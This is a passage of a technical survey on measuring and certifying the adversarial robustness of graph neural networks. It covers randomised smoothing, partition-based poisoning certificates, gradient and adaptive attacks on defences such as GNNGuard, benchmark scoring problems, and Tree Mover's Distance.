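The method works with any architecture, including GCNs and GATs of any depth, because it uses only their predicted labels. It can handle changes to binary features the same way as changes to edges. Larger graphs make each run slower and require a smaller $p_+$, since the number of possible false edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. But each noisy copy provides a vote for every node, so it is practical to certify all the nodes in a graph together.

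A prediction without a certificate may still be robust. The calculation covers every model that could have produced the same vote probability, so a missing certificate means that at least one of those models would fail, though the smoothed GNN being tested might not.

### Partition and vote

To handle poisoning, the previous two approaches would have to account for how each change affects the trained weights. Partitioning avoids this by limiting how many models each change can affect. Levine and Feizi proposed the method for images in 2021. They split the training data into $k$ parts, trained a separate classifier on each, and combined their predictions by vote.

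*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies the same argument to graphs. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number, assigns each edge to a part based on the features of the two nodes it connects. The assignment doesn't depend on any other edge, so adding or deleting one edge alters only one part. The classifiers for the other parts train on the same data as before and, if training has no uncontrolled randomness, end up with the same weights. For attacks on labels, the hash function distributes the labels in the same way.

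Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. A poisoned edge or label can change at most one vote. At worst, this vote moves from $c$ to its closest rival and reduces the gap by two. The prediction is therefore safe against

$$r=\Big\lfloor\tfrac12\Big(n_c-\max_{j\ne c}\big(n_j+\mathbf 1[j<c]\big)\Big)\Big\rfloor$$

changes. The term $\mathbf 1[j<c]$ is 1 if the rival has a lower class number, because ties go to the lower number.

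For example, suppose 80 classifiers cast 52 votes for class 2, 20 for class 1 and 8 for class 3. Then $r=\lfloor(52-21)/2\rfloor=15$. After 15 poisoned edges, the worst possible result is 37 votes to 35, and class 2 still wins. A sixteenth could produce a tie at 36, which class 1 would win. Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee robustness to more than $k/2$ changes, so a strong certificate requires many parts.

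Image datasets are large enough to divide in this way. Levine and Feizi split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts and reached a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels. Graph datasets are much smaller. On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 documents in seven classes, Gosch and colleagues train with 843 labels. Dividing these among 80 parts leaves about 10 labels per classifier, and the accuracy of the vote falls to about 40%, compared with 78.77% for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 parts, the accuracy is just over 20%.

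When the edges of Cora-ML are split into 50 parts, each classifier gets only about 160 of the 7,981 edges, and nearly all documents have no neighbours. With more than about 30 parts, the vote is less accurate than a network that ignores edges, and no change to the edges can affect that network's predictions.

### Adding labels and links

Gosch and colleagues' method, deep Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), generates the data missing from each part of the partition. It processes each part separately because sharing information between parts would let one poisoned item influence several classifiers.

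To avoid false labels, ST-GPA first spreads the few labels in each part along the graph's edges, which all the parts share in this setting. It adds the 50 highest-scoring documents for each class to the training examples, trains a GNN on the larger set, and then adds that model's most confident predictions. Label spreading comes first because it requires no training, whereas a GNN trained on only 10 labels makes poor predictions.

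When the defense is against false edges, all the parts share the labels instead. ST-GPA trains a GNN on each part, links the documents that the GNN most confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the denser graph.

The repaired votes are typically 70% to 80% accurate when nothing is poisoned. On Cora-ML, three architectures (GCN, GAT and APPNP, which spreads its predictions with PageRank) reach about 80% when the labels are split, 76% when the edges are split and 67% when both are. The gain can be large for other models, such as NodeFormer, a graph transformer whose accuracy rose from 20% to over 70% with the labels split into 40 parts.

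These figures are the starting points of the certified accuracy curves. The number of parts limits how far the curves can extend. The main experiments on Cora-ML use 80 parts for labels and 800 for edges, so they can certify at most 40 false labels or 400 changed edges, about 5% of the total in each case. An easier two-class version of Cora-ML allows a comparison with LabelCert, which gives exact certificates for infinitely wide networks but only for very small sets of labels.

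| Share of labels changed | ST-GPA, certified accuracy | LabelCert, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

The methods are about equally good here, although the spread at 5% is too large to rank them. ST-GPA has the advantage of working with ordinary networks and far larger graphs. Its label certificates extend to OGBN-Arxiv, which has 169,343 documents, but its edge certificates don't because generating links becomes too slow. Simultaneous attacks on labels and edges remain a problem on small graphs, where only about 10 parts are possible and the resulting certificates hardly cover even one false label or edge.

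ST-GPA also assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well above 70%. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class.

Gosch and colleagues' results for edge certificates don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the links that the certificates protect. With 800 parts, each classifier for Cora-ML receives about 10 real links and, in most of the experiments, up to 20 times as many synthetic links as there are real links in the whole graph. Changing the real links can't do much damage to a model that barely uses them. With no real links at all, the same procedure would be immune to every change in the edges, but Gosch and colleagues don't test how accurate it would be.

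### Checking the comparison with PGNNCert

Li and colleagues had already applied partitioning to GNNs in 2025 with PGNNCert. One version distributes edges, as ST-GPA does. The other assigns all of a node's outgoing edges to the same part, so a new node counts as one change no matter how many edges it has. They report a certified accuracy of 58.8% on Cora-ML with 60 parts and a perturbation size of 25.

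Gosch and colleagues reran the second version with the original code and data splits and found that, on every dataset, its certified accuracy was below the accuracy of a network without edges. This would make its certificates against edge changes worthless. The PGNNCert paper doesn't include such a network, so its figures can't confirm this directly. The table compares PGNNCert's accuracy before any poisoning with the accuracy that Gosch and colleagues report for an MLP on their own splits.

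| Dataset | PGNNCert with GCNs | MLP without edges |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 68% | 74.0% |
| CiteSeer | 67% | 70.4% |
| PubMed | 83% to 85% | 73.1% |

The first two rows support the criticism, but the third appears to contradict it. The different splits may explain part of this. PGNNCert also divides PubMed's 44,338 links into 50 parts, so each classifier has only about 890 of them and at least 91% of the documents receive nothing from a neighbour. An accuracy of 85% despite this suggests that a good network without edges could do about as well. So the criticism is plausible for PubMed too, and the MLP in the table, which has only eight hidden units, is probably a weak baseline. A stronger one would also be harder for ST-GPA to beat.

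PGNNCert's guarantees for node classification have two other problems. First, Li and colleagues describe a perturbation size of 25 as 25 arbitrary edges or nodes in both versions. But in the second version, an undirected edge consists of two directed ones that may fall into different parts, so they count it twice in their theorem. The guarantee therefore covers only 12 undirected edges. Second, Gosch and colleagues object that every node's features appear in all the parts. Changing the features of one labelled training node can therefore alter every classifier at once.

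Both methods work with any GNN but require training dozens or hundreds of them. PGNNCert also covers graph classification, where it can divide each training graph into parts. Neither method can show that an uncertified prediction is breakable, because the formula assumes that every poisoned edge or label flips a vote in the most damaging way. Real attacks have done far less damage. When Mettack made 40 changes to Cora-ML, well beyond the certified size, PGNNCert's accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. An attack designed on a single GCN also had little effect on ST-GPA. But neither attack took the partitioning into account, and Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to build one that does.

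## Accuracy under attack

The most common way to test a GNN's robustness is to attack it and count its mistakes. Attacked accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly after the attack. The misclassification rate is the share of attacked nodes that the model gets wrong. Researchers who report this rate often attack only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, so in an evasion test the attack caused every mistake.

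Like any result from an attack, both measures give only a lower bound on the possible harm, because a stronger attack within the same budget could reduce accuracy further and raise the misclassification rate.

A global attack alters the graph once to cause as many mistakes as possible. A targeted attack alters the graph separately for each target, with a fresh budget, so a success rate of 30% with one edge per target doesn't mean that a single edge could cause all those mistakes. We can combine the results of several targeted attacks to get a better lower bound on the share of vulnerable nodes. If one attack succeeds on nodes 1 and 2 out of ten and another succeeds on nodes 3 and 4, each has a success rate of 20%, but at least 40% of the nodes are vulnerable.

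### How attacks choose their changes

The simplest attacks follow a rule, such as adding random edges. Most stronger attacks use gradients. They treat each entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous variable and calculate which entries, if changed, would increase the model's loss fastest.

The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) calculates this gradient once and flips the edges that look most harmful. It is fast but imprecise, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and flipping an edge is a large one. Nettack and Mettack flip one edge at a time and reassess the graph after each flip. Neither undoes an earlier flip, so they may miss two changes that do harm only in combination.

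PGD gives every possible edge a probability of being flipped. It repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to increase the loss, then scales them back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget. Finally, it draws several graphs using the probabilities and keeps the most harmful one. PGD needs a probability for every pair of nodes, which means 3.67 million probabilities for Cora and 14.3 billion for OGBN-Arxiv.

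PR-BCD, short for projected randomised block coordinate descent, was the solution of Geisler and colleagues to this problem. It works on a random block of possible edges at a time, discards those that turn out to be unpromising, and draws new ones to replace them. The memory it needs depends on the size of the block instead of the number of possible edges. (This is the attack whose deletions had the smallest operator norm on Cora.)

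For poisoning, an attacker can reuse a graph from an evasion attack or follow gradients through training, as Mettack does. Injection attacks add new nodes with their own links and features, much as a fraudster might open fake accounts, and leave the existing nodes and edges unchanged.

An attacker who can't see the model usually trains a substitute, called a surrogate, and attacks that instead. The resulting changes to the graph may work on the real model too, but they can fail just because the two models work differently. An adaptive attack avoids this problem by using knowledge of the model and its defence.

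### A score that depends on the list of attacks

Different attacks produce different accuracies, so a benchmark has to decide how to combine them. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, give the most weight to the most harmful attacks. They sort a model's accuracies from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le s_{(2)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$, and calculate

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{(i)}/i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i^2}.$$

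For accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80%, the weights are proportional to 1, 1/4 and 1/9, and the score is 46.9. If we add a fourth attack that leaves accuracy at 80%, the score rises to 48.4, although the model is the same and we have no new evidence that it is robust. Adding more attacks of this strength can raise the score to almost 52.6.

Adding a weak attack can even reverse a ranking. A second model with accuracies of 45%, 51% and 56% scores 47.0, slightly ahead of the first. If the fourth attack leaves its accuracy at 56%, its score rises only to 47.4, and the first model overtakes it despite doing worse under the most harmful attack. The lowest accuracy doesn't have this defect, because a weak attack leaves it unchanged and a stronger attack can only reduce it.

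Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that rankings and weights will change as new attacks appear. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but scores calculated from different lists of attacks aren't comparable. The published scores also appear to treat the accuracy without any attack as the result of one more attack. For example, an undefended GAT has a published score of 47.45 on the low-degree test nodes of the benchmark's largest graph. The formula gives 47.46 when it includes the accuracy without an attack and 47.2 when it doesn't.

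The benchmark's separate scores for low-, middle- and high-degree nodes are more informative than its single score. After removing the 5% of nodes with the lowest degrees and the 5% with the highest, the benchmark splits the rest into three equal groups by degree and samples test nodes from each. On the same graph, which has 659,574 nodes, an injection attack called TDGIA reduced the GAT's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% in the low-degree group, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% in the high-degree group.

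Adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns, almost eliminated the loss of accuracy in the low-degree group. The GAT's accuracy was then 59.7% without an attack and 59.5% under TDGIA. These figures may overstate its robustness, because TDGIA chose its changes by attacking a surrogate model. An attack on the adversarially trained GAT itself might have done much more damage.

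### Attacks built for the defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) investigated how much difference this makes. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. Three, Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and ProGNN, clean up the graph. GRAND changes the training, and GNNGuard, RGCN (also called RobustGCN) and Soft-Median-GDC change how nodes combine information from their neighbours.

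They designed adaptive attacks on each defence, with full knowledge of the model, its weights and the data. SVD-GCN shows why this takes more than running a standard attack on the defended model. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation built from its leading eigenvectors, which removes most of the edges that Nettack adds. Gradients through the approximation are too unstable to guide an attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used a substitute for it during the attack:

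$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx \text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W .$$

Here LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and the circle multiplies matching entries. Each entry of $W$ estimates how much of a changed edge will survive the approximation. The attacker can then look for edges that are both harmful and likely to survive. These edges often connect to nodes with many neighbours. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora ML reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, while the one on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

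To summarise results over many budgets, they plotted accuracy under the strongest attack at each budget. For global attacks, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of an MLP that ignores edges, stopping where the two meet because beyond that point it would be better to ignore the graph. For targeted attacks, they used the whole area under the curve.

Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average, compared with attacks designed on an ordinary GCN. The corresponding drop in accuracy can be only a few percentage points. For example, an attack might steadily lower a defence's accuracy from 80% to an MLP's 60% by changing 10% of the edges. If an adaptive attack does the same by changing only 6%, the area is 40% smaller. With 3% of the edges changed, accuracy is then 70% under the adaptive attack and 74% under the other.

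Under the strongest attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some cases, but it was smaller than their designers had reported. The defences were tested under favourable conditions, because Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned each defence to improve its robustness against adaptive attacks without losing ordinary accuracy. They tuned the GCN in the same way.

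No single set of changes worked best against every defence. Adding links to high-degree nodes was especially effective against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model harmed it more than any attack designed for another model. The altered graphs have been published as a first test for new defences. A defence that fails on one of these graphs isn't robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection hadn't included the graphs altered to attack it.

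There is less evidence on how later defences hold up against adaptive attacks. The tests described earlier of GCORN under combined changes and of ST-GPA both used attacks designed on an ordinary GCN. In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues aimed PR-BCD directly at defended models and report that its results differed only marginally from those with a fixed surrogate. However, they deliberately left out attacks tailored to a particular defence, the kind that worked against SVD-GCN.

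### The 2026 benchmark

To find out how much published results depend on experimental choices, Ngo and colleagues tested seven attacks on four ordinary GNNs and a range of defences, using six datasets. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are homophilic citation networks, in which linked nodes usually belong to the same class. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages, in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. They used OGBN-Arxiv to test larger graphs, but only three of the attacks finished on it within the 120-hour limit.

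The paper reports over 453,000 experiments, counting each training run as one. Its breakdown adds up to about 439,000 at most, because the total for tuning mistakenly includes a column that lists the number of settings per model. The abstract gives the number of defences as eight, while the main text and several tables give nine. Nine is correct, since the detailed discussion of eight defences leaves out NoisyGNN, which appears in the results. The seven attacks are six published ones and a simple baseline that Ngo and colleagues designed.

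More than three quarters of the training runs were used for tuning. For each of five random splits of the data, each model's settings were chosen by its accuracy on unaltered validation nodes, as someone deploying the model would choose them. The surrogates were also tuned. Compared with fixed settings, tuning changed the misclassification rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, with individual changes ranging from a fall of 16.4 points to a rise of 19.1, which is enough to change which attack looks strongest.

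Each test used 50 target nodes the model had classified correctly: the ten with the highest degrees, the ten with the lowest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten chosen at random. Many earlier studies followed Nettack's selection of 40 nodes, which takes margins into account but not degrees. The new selection covers more kinds of node, but it still isn't a representative sample, so a rate of 30% on these targets doesn't mean 30% of all correctly classified nodes are vulnerable.

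### One changed edge on Cora

The table shows the misclassification rates when each attack could add or remove one edge per target. SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack chooses edges by the structural roles of nodes. L1D-RND is the simple baseline.

| Attack | GCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, evasion | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2% | 15.5% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
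| FGA | 27.9% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 33.5% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 31.7% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 32.8% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 29.3% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 33.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% |

PR-BCD's evasion attack changed the GCN's prediction for about 16 of the 50 targets, but no evasion attack changed GNNGuard's prediction for more than about four on average. The attacks on GNNGuard differ too little to rank, since the rates varied by several points from run to run. Poisoning rates are slightly higher throughout, but retraining alone may cause some of those mistakes, especially among the ten targets with the smallest margins.

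The combined success rate of several attacks could also be much higher than the rate of any single attack. If all seven evasion attacks on GNNGuard used the same targets, the share misclassified under at least one attack is between 8.4% and 51.5%, depending on how much the attacks' successes overlap.

Averaged over the three citation networks and both settings, GNNGuard's rate rose from 5.5% with one edge to 17.6% with five. RobustGCN had the highest rates of the eight defences in the detailed comparison, at 28.8% with one edge and 55.6% with five. GCORN, which did well in its designers' experiments, was in between at 21.1% and 34.9%.

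Results on the Wikipedia networks show that testing with a single attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. With one edge perturbed, Nettack's evasion attack changed only 1.9% of the GCN's predictions on Squirrel, while PR-BCD changed 69.9%. Nettack was the strongest attack overall on the citation networks, so an attack that works well on some datasets can still miss most of a model's vulnerability on others.

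A defended model can also have a low misclassification rate because it ignores the graph. On Chameleon, every attack on GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero because GNNGuard had removed all the edges. The rate only counts nodes that were classified correctly before the attack, so it does not include any ordinary accuracy lost by removing the edges. The area measure of Mujkanovic and colleagues would not raise such a model's score for ignoring the graph.

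GRAND's average evasion rate, the share of attacks that succeed, falls from 19.1% on the citation networks to 3.3% on the Wikipedia networks. A lower rate is better for GRAND, but one discussion in the paper's appendix mistakenly describes the fall as a sharp deterioration in the defence. The main text correctly concludes from the same trend that defences held up better on the Wikipedia networks.

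### A nearly random baseline

L1D-RND has no surrogate and uses no gradients. At each step, it chooses at random between adding and removing an edge:

1. To add one, it samples some nodes that aren't connected to the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree.
2. To remove one, it samples some of the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the most influential. It measures influence by adding up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and the nodes around it.

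Attacking all 50 targets on Cora with one edge each took 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD. As expected, L1D-RND was the weakest attack on undefended models in the citation networks.

Against defended models, it often did better than the sophisticated attacks. On the citation networks, it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion comparisons and 18 of 45 poisoning comparisons. Against GRAND, it had the highest rate in 26 of 30 comparisons. Its evasion rate for GNNGuard on PubMed was 6.5%, compared with 4.3% for the best of the other attacks, but the variation between runs was again large.

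When an almost random attack does better than an optimised one, the optimised attack can't be close to the worst case. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the simpler attack may do better because defences are prepared for typical gradient-based changes but not for simpler ones. Another likely reason is that all six published attacks chose their edges using a GCN or a simplified GCN. The best edge for misleading a GCN may have no effect on a model that filters edges or averages over many altered copies of the features.

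The same concern applies to comparisons between undefended models. Ngo and colleagues call GraphSAGE the most resilient of the four, partly because Nettack's average evasion rate against it was 44.8%. But GraphSAGE may have done better because it resembles the surrogate less than the GCN does.

### Node degree

Nodes with few neighbours were far easier to attack. The table gives average misclassification rates for undefended models on Cora under evasion attacks by Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD.

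| Degree of the target | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 6% |
| 15 | 18% |

The decline isn't steady, and the figures for higher degrees vary widely between runs, but the overall trend is clear enough to affect any average. Considering degree when selecting targets lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 26.3 points for PR-BCD's evasion attack with three edges per target on a GCN on PubMed. Studies that don't deliberately include high-degree nodes can therefore make attacks look more effective and GNNs more fragile.

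Part of this effect comes from letting the attacker change the same number of edges for every target. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead set their budgets for targeted attacks in proportion to degree, up to twice the target's number of neighbours. They found that the number of changes needed to alter a prediction also usually grows in proportion to degree. High-degree nodes are therefore safer when the attacker's budget is a fixed number of edges, but not necessarily when it is proportional to degree.

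### Why GNNGuard looks so different in the two studies

GNNGuard had the lowest misclassification rates on the citation networks in 2026, yet it was one of the seven defences that lost much of their apparent robustness under adaptive attack. Ngo and colleagues list 5,069 edges for Cora and 3,668 for CiteSeer, the same numbers as Mujkanovic and colleagues, so a difference in datasets probably doesn't explain the conflicting results.

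Much of the difference is probably due to the exclusion of attacks built against a specific defence. Before each layer, GNNGuard compares the vectors of linked nodes and removes a link if their cosine similarity is below 0.1. Attacks designed on a GCN tend to add links between dissimilar nodes. If an attacker can add only one link and the filter removes it, the attack fails completely. An attacker who knows about the filter would instead delete a link, which GNNGuard can't restore, or add one to a node from another class that is similar enough to pass.

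The L1D-RND results give a rough idea of how much this matters. On Cora, GNNGuard's evasion rate is about half of the GCN's under L1D-RND, which isn't designed for either model. Under PR-BCD, which chose its edges by attacking a GCN, GNNGuard's rate is only a quarter of the GCN's. So GNNGuard seems to offer some protection against changes aimed at neither model, but its advantage is twice as large when the attack was aimed at a GCN.

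The marginal differences that Ngo and colleagues report for adaptive PR-BCD may not count against this explanation, because a standard attack aimed at a defended model can still miss the most harmful edges if it isn't adjusted to the defense. To attack GNNGuard effectively, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rearrange the calculation so that GNNGuard's filter didn't suppress the gradients of the edges it removes. They also had to increase a small constant in the formula to avoid numerical problems.

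The two studies also used different targets, budgets and model settings. A rate measured with one edge per target, on a set that includes the ten highest-degree and ten largest-margin nodes, will be lower than one measured with budgets of up to twice the target's degree. Ngo and colleagues chose GNNGuard's settings for ordinary accuracy, while Mujkanovic and colleagues chose them for robustness. No experiment changes the attacker's knowledge while keeping the targets, budget and model the same, so we can't say exactly how much of the difference is due to the exclusion.

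Leaving out these attacks is reasonable when studying attackers who don't know which defence they face, and Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that such attackers matter for security. But Zheng and colleagues argue that no one can count on keeping a defence completely secret, and GNNGuard's code is public. The 8% is therefore an estimate of the danger from uninformed attackers, not of the share of predictions that one edge can change.

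For evasion, that share could be measured exactly by testing every possible change to one edge. Cora has at most 3.67 million such changes, and running the model once on each altered graph gives new predictions for every node. At ten milliseconds per run, the full test would take about ten hours for each trained model. It would need no surrogate or gradients, and it would replace the lower bound with the true worst case for one edge.

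## Whether one measure can serve all models, datasets and attacks

Most robustness measures apply only to certain models, tasks or kinds of perturbation. The table lists the main ones described so far.

| Measure | What it establishes | Models | Perturbations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability bounds | Upper limit on the change in the output | GCN, GIN, single-head GAT, each with its own formula | Edges; features in simpler versions | Nodes; graphs if the readout has a known Lipschitz constant |
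| Expected vulnerability theorems | Upper limit on the change, in effect worst-case | GCN, GIN | Features; edges for the GCN | Both |
| Expected embedding perturbation | Average squared change over random features | GCN, simplified GIN | Edges | Both |
| Sampled vulnerability, G-RNA's score | Estimate of typical change | Any | Features or edges | Both |
| Slope, margin and radius | Estimate of sensitivity around one input | Any, but some need gradients | Features | Both |
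| SPADE, SAGMAN | Pairs of existing inputs that are close together but have distant outputs | Any | None | Separate inputs (SPADE), nodes (SAGMAN) |
| Exact verification | Proof that a label is safe, or a change that breaks it | Sum, maximum or mean aggregation, about three layers | Edges; features in GNNev | Both |
| Randomised smoothing | Certificate with a small chance of error | Any, once smoothed | Edges, binary features | Both |
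| Partition and vote | Certificate against poisoning | Any, as a voting ensemble | Training edges, labels or nodes | Nodes; graphs in PGNNCert |
| Accuracy under attack | Upper limit on worst-case accuracy | Any | Whatever the attack can change | Both |

Six of the ten rows apply to any model, but their values are not necessarily comparable between models. Abbahaddou and colleagues call their sampling method model-agnostic, and it can run on any architecture. However, the result depends on the threshold $\tau$, which they define differently for each task. In node classification, $\tau$ sets how many nodes an attack has to affect, while in graph classification it is a cut-off for the change in the softmax output. A vulnerability of 0.2 in one task therefore has no clear relation to the same value in the other.

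### Output scale

Two models for the same task can be just as hard to compare, because the scale of a model's output scores affects the robustness estimate but not the predicted labels. Multiplying the outputs by ten can raise an estimated vulnerability from zero to one. G-RNA's score and the circuit measures also depend on this scale.

The remedy is to compare the change with the margin. For a node with predicted class $c$, we can calculate the share of its lead that it loses to each rival and take the largest:

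$$e_v = \max_{j\ne c}\frac{(z_c-z_j)-(z'_c-z'_j)}{z_c-z_j}.$$

The label stays the same exactly when $e_v<1$. Multiplying all the scores by ten or adding a constant to every class's score doesn't change $e_v$. For the three made-up cases in the first section, $e_v$ is 0, 0.91 and 2. The only case above 1 is the one in which the label changed, which the Euclidean distance had ranked last.

A stability bound $U$ on the change in a node's scores gives $e_v\le\sqrt2\,U/m$, where $m$ is the margin. Researchers could therefore report bounds and measured changes on the same scale. Averages of $e_v$ are risky, because a single node that was almost tied can have a value in the thousands. The share of nodes with $e_v\ge1$ is safer, but it counts only the labels that changed or became tied. Models that predict a quantity, such as a film rating, have no margin and don't need one, because an error of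 0.8 rating points means the same thing for every model.

### Trivial robustness

Scaling by the margin doesn't identify a model that is stable because it doesn't use some or all of the graph data, such as a constant classifier or an MLP that takes only node features as input.

How much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring the edges depends on the data. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, some of whom later worked on ST-GPA, generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't. A parameter $K$ sets the distance between the two classes' average features, in standard deviations. Because the researchers knew how the graphs were generated, they could calculate the best accuracy any classifier could achieve. With $K=0.5$, it is 59.0% from features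 alone and 90.3% with the edges as well. With $K=4$, it rises to 97.5% and 99.0%. Ignoring the edges is therefore a terrible defence when $K=0.5$ but probably a sensible one when $K=4$, where it lowers the best achievable accuracy by only 1.5 points.

For edge attacks, papers should therefore report the accuracy of a well-tuned MLP alongside the ordinary accuracy that Günnemann asks for. Accuracy under attack already penalises useless models, but it doesn't show how well a model performs without an attack. A GNN that fell from 80% to 60% and an MLP that stayed at 60% would have the same accuracy under attack, but someone who expects attacks to be rare would prefer the GNN.

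### The size of a perturbation

Comparisons also require perturbations of equal size, and counting edges doesn't guarantee this. In tests by Gany and colleagues, deleting the same number of edges gave very different operator norms. The operator norm also misses some differences, since it is the same for any single deletion, whether the edge joined two documents with no other links or led to the best-connected document in the graph.

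Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, propose a distance based on what a GNN computes. An $L$-layer message-passing network builds a node's output from its computation tree. The node is the root, its neighbours are the children, their neighbours are the grandchildren, and so on for $L$ steps. A node can appear many times in the same tree, since each neighbour of the root also has the root as a neighbour.

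To compare two trees $T_a$ and $T_b$, we take the distance between the features of their roots and add the cost of matching their subtrees:

$$\text{TD}(T_a,T_b)=\|x_a-x_b\|+w\cdot\text{OT}\big(\text{subtrees of }T_a,\ \text{subtrees of }T_b\big).$$

OT stands for optimal transport, which here means pairing the subtrees to minimize the total distance within pairs. The distance within each pair is again TD, so the calculation repeats down to the lowest level. If one tree has fewer branches, blank trees with zero features fill the gaps. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two graphs is the smallest total distance possible when pairing all the computation trees of one graph with those of the other.

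The weight $w$ differs from level to level. For a GIN with $L$ layers, it follows Pascal's triangle, so that a node $k$ steps below the root counts $\binom{L}{k}$ times in total. This is the number of ways in which a message can travel $k$ steps in $L$ layers, because it can stay where it is in the other $L-k$. For a GIN that adds up its node vectors and classifies the sum, Chuang and Jegelka prove that

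$$|h(G)-h(\hat G)|\le\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L+1}K^{(l)}\Big)\,\text{TMD}(G,\hat G),$$

where $K^{(l)}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the learned function in layer $l$ and $K^{(L+1)}$ that of the final classifier. The model's weights affect only the product, and the graph affects only the distance.

On the three-node path, deleting an edge changes the two-layer GIN's node outputs from $(5,7,5)$ to $(4,4,1)$, so their sum falls by 8. The TMD between the two graphs is also 8, so the bound is exact here. The earlier layer-by-layer theorem gives a bound of 18 on the change in the sum. Chuang and Jegelka also derive bounds on the TMD that require only the original graph, and for this deletion their bound is 10.

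The improvement on large graphs can be enormous, because the trees count only the routes that pass through the altered edge. Take a two-layer GIN with unit weights and feature rows of length 1. If we delete the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, with degrees $d_u$ and $d_v$, the changes at all the nodes add up to at most

$$2+2(d_u+d_v).$$

On Cora, this bound is 6 for a link between two documents with no other links, and 340 for a link between the best-connected document and one with no other links. The layer-by-layer bound was about 17,600 for any deleted edge. The same reasoning limits the change at node $u$ itself to $2+d_v$. For the earlier example, a document with four neighbours that each have four neighbours, losing a link can move its scores by at most 6. Its label therefore cannot change if the margin exceeds 8.5, which is possible. The layer-by-layer bound guaranteed the label only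 for a margin too large to occur.

In experiments on MUTAG, the TMD between randomly chosen pairs of molecules correlated strongly with the difference between a trained GIN's outputs, while an older graph distance barely did. Distances between datasets also predicted lost accuracy. Chuang and Jegelka trained GINs on data from one group of rodents in a dataset of carcinogenic chemicals and tested them on the other groups. The correlation between distance and lost accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the older distance. Their test of small random perturbations is weaker evidence for the bound, because they replaced the theorem's constant with the largest ratio of output change to TMD in a sample of graphs, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

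TMD has drawbacks as a universal measure. Computing it took 0.34 seconds per pair for molecules with about 30 atoms and 32 seconds per pair for graphs with about 284 nodes. It can also be zero for different graphs. If all nodes have the same features, a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles have identical computation trees, so a limit on TMD would not stop an attacker from turning one into the other. The stability bound still holds, because a GIN gives both graphs the same output, but their correct labels might well differ.

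Different architectures also need different distances. Suppose a node has neighbours with values 1 and 5 and gains another with value 5. A sum rises from 6 to 11, while a maximum stays at 5. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves that networks that take a maximum have a Lipschitz property under a distance based on the Hausdorff distance. The Hausdorff distance depends on how far each member of one set is from the nearest member of the other, and ignores repetitions. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) uses a tree-based distance for those two tasks, again with weights for each level. *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses TMD but gives blank trees features that no real node can have. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (2024) covers message-passing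 networks more broadly, with constants that depend on the number of layers and the functions in them.

Even for the GIN, the weights in TMD change with depth, so a two-layer and a four-layer model with the same Lipschitz constant can respond differently to the same edge change. It seems better to use these distances in proofs and to define the budget by what could happen to the graph, such as how many links an attacker could forge at each node.

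### When the correct answer changes

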